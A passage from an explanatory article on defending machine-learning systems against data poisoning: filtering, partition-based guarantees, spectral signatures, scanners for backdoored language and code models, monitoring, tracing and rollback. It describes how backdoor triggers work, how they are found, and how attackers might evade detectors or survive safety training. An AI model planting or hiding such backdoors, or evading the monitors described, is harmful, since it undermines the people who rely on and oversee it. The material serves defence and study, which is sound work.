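| Clean | 154,907 | 844,493 | 999,400 |

Only about 0.4 per cent of the rejected files are poisoned, or one in 271. In general, if a filter catches a share r of the poison and rejects a share f of clean records, and the poisoning rate is p, the poisoned share of its rejections is

rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

For half of the rejections to be poison, f would have to fall from 15.5 per cent to about 0.06 per cent.

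The filter is still useful for cleaning data, since it cuts the poisoning rate from 0.06 to 0.003 per cent, but it is a poor way to detect an attack. Analysts can't inspect 155,000 rejected files to find the 574 poisoned ones, and rejection is almost no evidence that a file's author meant harm. If the vendor discards the rejected files, it may lose the unusual harmless programs that its detector most needs in its training data. The 26 poisoned files that remain might also be enough to protect one piece of malware. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, five altered copies of each target caused more than half of the targets to be misjudged.

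### Limiting what each record can do

A company can also try to limit the effect of any poison that gets in. The joint guidance suggests adding clean data to outnumber the poison, but this may not help if an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned records rather than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for language models. Regularisation penalises extreme parameter values and so reduces the effect of any single record, but Koh and colleagues found that it can make a model easier to poison.

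Differentially private training, designed to protect personal data, caps how far each record can move the model's parameters and adds random noise. Goldblum and colleagues explain that changing a few records therefore has a limited effect on the model. The protection weakens as the number of poisoned records grows, and the noise can reduce accuracy.

Splitting the data gives a stronger guarantee. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training records into partitions, trains one model on each, and combines the models' predictions by vote. A formula assigns each record to a partition using only that record's contents, so adding a record doesn't move the others and can change at most one model's vote.

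Suppose 80 of 100 models call a file malicious and 20 call it harmless. An attacker who changes 30 votes produces a tie, and a fixed rule decides who wins it, so the attacker needs 30 or 31. If the winning answer has a votes and the runner-up has b, the result is safe against any

⌊(a − b) / 2⌋

added or deleted records, where the brackets mean rounding down and b counts as one higher if the runner-up would win a tie. Altering an existing record counts as two changes, because it amounts to deleting one record and adding another, possibly in a different partition. In the example, 15 or 16 altered records might therefore be enough.

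The guarantee is that poison won't change the answer, but the answer may still be wrong. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that the guarantee also covers backdoors, provided that the trigger doesn't already fool models trained on clean data. The joint guidance also recommends combining several models, on the grounds that poison may affect only some of them. But poison can affect all of them if they learn from the same records.

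The number of records that the method can tolerate varies widely. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the answers for at least half of the test images against more than 500 added images. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, they could do so against only nine added images.

Each model is trained on only a fraction of the data, which lowers accuracy. In *The energetic cost of mitigating AI attacks in cellular networks* (2026), accuracy fell as the number of partitions grew, and was around 80 per cent with the 15 partitions finally chosen. Targeted errors stayed below 1 per cent when up to 15 per cent of the data was poisoned, but reached 28 per cent when 40 per cent was poisoned.

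Few security teams could use a detector that is wrong one time in five. Severi and colleagues rule out guaranteed defences for security products because these defences make the models too inaccurate. They also note that there are often too few malicious examples to divide among partitions. The Italian bank's dataset had about 4,850 payments labelled as fraud, so each of 100 partitions would have contained fewer than 50 on average.

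Fewer partitions may sometimes be enough. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) found that a few models that were individually resistant to false labels could give stronger guarantees than a very large number of partitions, but this result covers only label flipping and very wide neural networks. There may also be little room to improve on partitioning. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that it already comes within a constant factor of the best possible protection if the models learn from as little data as possible, but the underlying limit is unproven.

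The guarantee also depends on how many partitions a single poisoned item can affect. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) addresses this problem for linked data. Bank payments are linked because each one changes the customer's average, which is a feature of later payments. If a customer's payments are spread over ten partitions, one fraud might change ten votes, and three frauds could overturn a vote of 80 to 20. The bank could keep each customer's payments in one partition, but if the model used the recipient's history, payments from different customers to the same recipient would still link the partitions.

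## Testing the trained model and tracing bad decisions

Some poison will get past any check on incoming records, so a company also has to examine the model it has trained. The usual examination is a random test, which is a poor way to find a targeted attack. Suppose one user accounts for 1 in 2,000 alerts. The chance that a random test of 1,000 alerts contains none of that user's is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.61

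Even when a test includes the user, overall accuracy falls by only 0.05 percentage points if the model goes from judging all of that user's alerts correctly to judging all of them wrongly.

A larger random test is an inefficient remedy. The company would need about 6,000 alerts for a 95 per cent chance of including one from this user, and only the malicious ones matter to the attacker. If a tenth of the user's alerts are malicious, the company would need about 60,000 for the same chance of including one of those. It is more efficient to test a fixed number of malicious cases for each user, supplier or merchant, and a fixed number of qualified people from each group of applicants. If the model catches all 30 of a user's malicious test alerts, it is unlikely to be missing more than about one in ten of that user's malicious alerts overall.

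Few users have a history of 30 real attacks, so a security team can instead take known malicious alerts from other accounts and change only the username. If the model flags the originals but dismisses the copies, the username caused the dismissal. This test would have shown whether the poisoned triage models had learned to ignore Alice or had stopped flagging anything. It is harder in fraud detection, where the bank would also have to recalculate every feature that depends on the customer's history.

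Testing many groups produces false alarms. Suppose a clean model misses 10 per cent of malicious alerts, and the team tests it on ten alerts for each of 2,000 users. About 26 users will have four or more misses by chance. The team can then retest the model on new alerts for those users. Most of their miss rates will fall back to normal, but the rate for a user the attacker has targeted will stay high.

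The test cases should come from a fixed set whose labels people have verified, and the company should keep that set out of training. It can then compare two versions of the model case by case, because versions with similar scores can make different mistakes. For example, if the old version gets 950 of 1,000 cases right and the new one gets 948, the new version may have got 30 cases wrong that the old one got right, and 28 right that the old one got wrong. If 12 of those 30 involve the same supplier, the company should find out why. The set will go out of date, so the company has to add new cases while keeping the old ones.

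These tests cover only the groups that testers have thought to list. A trigger may be unrelated to any user or supplier, such as an odd file size or a line of unused code, and defenders have to look for these triggers in other ways.

### Spectral signatures

When a model processes a record, it turns the record into a long list of numbers, known as its internal representation. Records with the same trigger often have similar representations, because the model relies on the trigger to choose its answer. The spectral signatures method uses this similarity to find poison in six steps:

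1. Train the model on the suspect data.
2. Collect the internal representations of all records with the same label.
3. Subtract their average from each one.
4. Find the direction in which the results vary most.
5. Score each record by its squared distance from the average along that direction.
6. Remove the records with the highest scores and retrain.

If R(x) is a record's representation, R̄ the average and v the main direction, the score is ((R(x) − R̄) · v)².

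The method works only if there are enough poisoned records to create the main direction of variation. Suppose the trigger moves each poisoned record 10 units in one direction, along which clean records have a variance of 1. At a poisoning rate of 5 per cent, the poison adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10², or 4.75, to the variance. At 0.1 per cent, it adds only about 0.1. Some ordinary difference, such as function length, will then probably account for more of the variance, and the method will remove the wrong records. This may be why the method found none of the 20 poisoned functions among 300,000 in the code-summary experiments.

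Defenders can score records along several directions instead of one. For code models, they usually use ten directions and remove 1.5 times as many records as they believe are poisoned. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (Le, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2025) compared 28 settings, including this one, that varied the number of directions, the share of data removed and the model that supplied the representations. The attacks made a model that summarises Python functions produce one fixed sentence, and they succeeded every time when no defence was used.

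Each cell in the table gives the attack success rate after cleaning, first with the usual setting and then with the best one.

| Trigger | 1% poisoned | 5% poisoned | 10% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical in every function | 0% / 0% | 98% / 28% | 100% / 42% |
| Varied by simple rules | 0% / 0% | 100% / 4% | 100% / 99% |
| Adapted to each function | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 39% / 14% |

Le and colleagues report that the usual setting was not the best in six of the nine cases, and that the best setting reduced attack success in those six by an average of 41.67 percentage points. Attack success was lower with the best setting in only five of the six, since in the other case it was zero with both settings.

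A defender can't simply adopt the best settings, because Le and colleagues chose them after measuring how well each attack survived, and no setting was best in every case. The pattern was clearest at a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, where attacks succeeded 11 per cent of the time on average when the defence used ten or more directions and 98 per cent when it used three or fewer. At higher rates, using fewer directions worked slightly better, but the differences were smaller than the margins of error.

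A defence that removes most of the poison may still fail. If 10 per cent of a dataset is poisoned and a defence catches 90 per cent of the poison, about 1 per cent of the remaining data is still poisoned. In these experiments, that was enough for the attack to succeed completely. How well a defence worked was therefore only weakly correlated with the share of poison it removed (rank correlation 0.31), and more strongly correlated with the share of the remaining data that was clean (0.76).

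The method did worse on a newer model, Qwen2.5-Coder. At a poisoning rate of 1 per cent, the attack with an identical trigger still succeeded every time after cleaning, although less than 0.1 per cent of the remaining records were poisoned.

### Searching a model for triggers

A company that has only the finished model can't use spectral signatures, but it can search for inputs that make the model misbehave. If the model is a classifier with a few possible answers, the defender takes each answer y in turn and looks for a short text t that minimises

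average of L(f(x + t), y) over a few clean cases x

Here f is the model and L is its loss when y is treated as the correct answer. If one answer is much easier to produce than the others, the model may have a backdoor, and t may resemble its trigger.

This is harder with a language model, because the attacker's answer could be any text. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that narrows the search using text the model has memorised. The accompanying paper, *Extracting and Reconstructing LLM Backdoor Triggers* (2026), found that poisoned models often repeat whole poisoning examples, including the trigger. Microsoft prompts the model with special markers from its chat format and collects the fragments it outputs. The scanner then picks out possible triggers and ranks them by their effect on the model. A trigger tends to draw the model's attention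 away from the rest of the prompt, and it makes the output much less random if the backdoor has a fixed answer. The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger, because incomplete or altered versions often activate the backdoor too.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models that had backdoors with fixed answers, and it raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen is a small sample, and a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in ten would still have a 25 per cent chance of flagging none of them. Six other models had backdoors that made them write insecure code in varying forms, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of these. The scanner needs the model's files, so it can't check a model that a vendor offers only over the internet.

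A backdoor triggered by a subject instead of a phrase may leave fewer traces. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model with a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 random outputs was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. This tested the scanner's premise, not the whole scanner. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to work out triggers of this kind when they already knew what the backdoor did. They succeeded with simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

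*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to search for triggers without running the model. For all 14 ordinary backdoors tested on two small language models, a statistic calculated from the weights ranked part of the trigger above everything else in the vocabulary. In eight other models trained to defeat the method, the weights still contained traces of the trigger, but it no longer ranked first overall.

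*Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, a benchmark of detection methods, found that some could flag a poisoned model but none could reliably reveal the backdoor. A flag may be enough for a company to reject a model it is considering buying. A company that already uses the model also needs to know the trigger, the input that activates the backdoor, to work out which past decisions to check.

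### A scanner that needs only the model's output

Yan and colleagues designed their scanner for customers who can query a code generator but can't see its weights or training data. The scanner relies on the fact that a poisoned generator that has written the first token of the attacker's code tends to write the rest, even without the trigger.

The defender names a type of flaw and collects 20 harmless, unfinished programs in which a programmer might introduce it. The scanner adds the same token to the end of all 20 and has the model continue each one. It compares the structure of the results, ignoring differences such as variable names. If many share a structure, a second language model checks whether that structure contains the flaw. The scanner repeats this for each token in a vocabulary until it finds the flaw or six hours pass.

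An earlier scanner, BAIT, looked for continuations with the same wording, which is a poor sign of poisoning in code. For instance, a clean model may list the months every time it sees the word "month". BAIT flagged 70 per cent of clean models, while the new scanner flagged two of 27 (7.41 per cent). The new scanner also flagged all 84 poisoned models of the same size, although its reported precision implies that it identified the wrong code in three of them. A scan took about an hour on average.

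Yan and colleagues also tried to evade their own scanner. Using less poison didn't work, because the scanner could find the flaw before the attack became reliable. They then planted three versions of the same flaw in one model. The scanner missed one, but the model suggested that version first for only one of 20 prompts.

The main tests covered just three types of flaw, and poisoned records made up 1 to 5 per cent of the fine-tuning data. The scanner can't find a type of flaw that the defender hasn't named. If ten of 1,000 models were poisoned, it would flag those ten and about 73 clean ones. It might be right to flag some of the clean models, because a model can learn to write insecure code from the code of careless programmers.

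### Triggers that nobody planted

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Code Understanding*, searched for triggers in code models that nobody had poisoned. They found these triggers, which they call natural backdoors, in models of several designs and sizes. In tests on flaw-detection models, they inserted names chosen to change the model's verdict. This changed 62 to 74 per cent of UniXcoder's verdicts, but only 3 to 10 per cent of CodeT5's. In one example, CodeBERT classified defective code as safe after they renamed a single variable.

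Chen and colleagues attribute natural backdoors partly to bias in the training data. If a variable name happens to appear mostly in safe functions, a model may learn to treat it as a sign of safety, just as it would after a clean-label attack. Bias may not explain every case. The name that fooled CodeBERT combined five words, one of which never appears in the dataset, so using it may be closer to an ordinary evasion attack than to exploiting something the model learned.

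Finding a trigger therefore proves that a model has a weakness, but not that anybody planted it. The trigger's strength is one clue, since planted triggers changed almost every verdict. The model's internal representations are another, since records with a planted trigger formed separate clusters there, while records with a natural trigger that nobody planted stayed mixed with ordinary records. But a weak planted trigger might look natural by both measures.

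The training data can provide better evidence of whether a trigger was planted. Hundreds of near-identical records from one contributor, all with the trigger and the same label, would be hard to explain as coincidence. Training a second model on the same data wouldn't show whether the trigger was planted, because a planted trigger would work on both models and natural triggers often do too.

The company has to deal with the weakness in either case, since an attacker who discovers a natural trigger can use it for evasion. Chen and colleagues tested several defences against the natural triggers they had found. Unlearning (here, further training to cancel a known trigger's effect) worked well, but the others did not work consistently.

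### Monitoring live decisions

Attackers can choose cases that no test set contains, so the company also has to check decisions after release. It can run an older model alongside the new one and compare their answers. If the new model dismisses 2 per cent of the alerts that the old one flags overall, but 60 per cent of those for one account, the security team should read that account's alerts.

Comparing the new model with an older one gradually becomes less useful as the company's normal activity changes, and a slow attack may already have affected the older model. A model trained separately on other data avoids the second problem, but it will disagree with the new model for many harmless reasons.

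To distinguish ordinary drift from an attack, the company can train another model only on recent records from trusted sources, with labels that people have checked. If this model makes the same new decisions, the underlying activity has probably changed. If it doesn't, the unchecked records are more likely to be the cause, though their errors may be accidental.

Two models can miss the same attack, so people also need to read some of the cases that both dismissed. Suppose a model dismisses 9,000 alerts a day, five of which are real attacks. A random sample of 100 has about a 5 per cent chance of including a real attack. After 30 days of sampling, the chance of finding at least one is 81 per cent, but by then an intruder may have been in the network for a month.

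The team can improve its chances by reading every dismissed alert on which the models disagree and randomly sampling the rest. Reviewers should decide before they see the model's answer, or they may repeat it. Employers can sample rejected applicants in the same way, and banks can sample payments they allowed.

A company with access to a language model's internals can also watch for signs that a backdoor is active. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes simple classifiers that use a model's internal activity to predict when it is about to carry out a planted behaviour. They achieved a ROC AUC above 0.99 in controlled experiments, even when their training examples didn't reveal the trigger. But an attacker who knew about such a classifier could train the backdoor to avoid it.

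### Finding the records responsible

Tracing starts from a confirmed bad decision and works back to the training records that caused it. *Poison Forensics* (2022) studies this for neural networks, and *UTrace* (2024) studies it for models that several parties train together while keeping their data private. When the parties can't inspect each other's records, it may be most useful to identify which party supplied the poisoned data.

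The investigator should first run the case through earlier versions of the model. If a version trained before the suspect records arrived makes the same mistake, the cause is more likely to be evasion or a natural weakness than poisoning.

Removing a batch of records and retraining the model can show whether those records caused a mistake. This test can miss a poisoned batch, though, because the remaining poison may be enough to keep a backdoor working. Testing incoming files one at a time has the same weakness.

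Adding batches to a trusted older dataset avoids this problem. With a year of suspect data, the investigator can train 12 models, each on the trusted data plus one suspect month. If the mistake appears when May's records are added, the investigator can divide those records by contributor and repeat the test. A slow attack might not show up in any single month, so the investigator can also add the months cumulatively and see when the model's score on the case starts to change.

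Large models cost too much to retrain many times. Investigators can instead estimate how each record changed the parameters during training, and first examine the records whose changes pushed the model most towards the wrong answer. They should still confirm the result by retraining without those records.

All of this requires the company to log the case exactly as the model received it, the version of the model that produced the decision, and the version of the data that trained it. Tracing can identify the records that led to a bad decision, but it doesn't establish who, if anyone, is to blame. The record responsible could be an honest merchant's mistaken report or a file that somebody copied in good faith.

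### Rolling back, retraining and reviewing

A company that discovers poisoning should first stop automatic retraining, so that the model's bad decisions don't become new labels. It can then return to the last version trained before the earliest suspect record arrived, which may date from long before the first visible damage. The older version won't detect recent kinds of fraud or malware, so the company may need temporary rules or extra reviewers until it has repaired the model.

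Deleting the original poisoned records may not clean the training data. Suppose 200 poisoned payments entered a bank's training data in March, and by June the model had labelled 3,000 fraudulent payments legitimate. If the bank deletes only the 200, the next model will still learn from the 3,000 false labels. The bank has to recheck every label that the poisoned model assigned.

Retraining from a clean version is safer than correcting the poisoned one. Microsoft cites research by Anthropic in which a range of safety-training methods failed to remove backdoors from language models. Other researchers have had more success with targeted latent adversarial training, which trains a model to behave properly even when its internal representations are disturbed. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that this training improved backdoor removal in the tested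 models without knowledge of the trigger. After such a repair, a company still has to test the model on the traced cases and on any trigger it has found.

The company should also run the repaired model on the decisions that the poisoned one made. If the two models disagree on 1,800 of 900,000 cases, people can review those 1,800, beginning with any that resemble the known attack. The repaired model must use the inputs that were available when each decision was made, because a customer's payment history will have changed since. Some harm is permanent, since a thief may have spent the money and an employer may have filled the job. But the bank can compensate the customer, the employer can reconsider the applicant for other jobs, and both can correct the labels.

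### When only the vendor holds the training data

Many companies buy their models and never see the training data. How they can test a model depends on whether they have its files or can only send it inputs.

| Step | Customer can only send cases | Customer has the model's files |
|---|---|---|
| Test by group, with a fixed set | Yes | Yes |
| Compare with another model | Yes | Yes |
| Scan a code generator's output | If the product returns the model's unedited continuations | Yes |
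| Scan attention patterns or weights | No | Yes |
| Use spectral signatures | No | No |
| Trace a decision to training records | No | No |
| Roll back | If the vendor still offers the older version | If the customer kept a copy |
| Review past decisions | With its own logs | With its own logs |

A customer should repeat its fixed tests after every announced update and at regular intervals in between, in case the vendor changes the model without saying so. The customer should also ask the vendor to exclude the test set from training if it trains on customers' cases.

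The contract can fill some of the gaps by requiring the vendor to announce new versions, keep the previous one available for a set period and investigate bad decisions that customers report. To start tracing a decision, the vendor needs the exact case, the date and the model version, which the customer can supply. The vendor may be unable to show the customer the responsible records if they belong to other customers. But once the vendor has retrained the model without those records, the customer can test it on the same case and on similar ones that the vendor hasn't seen.
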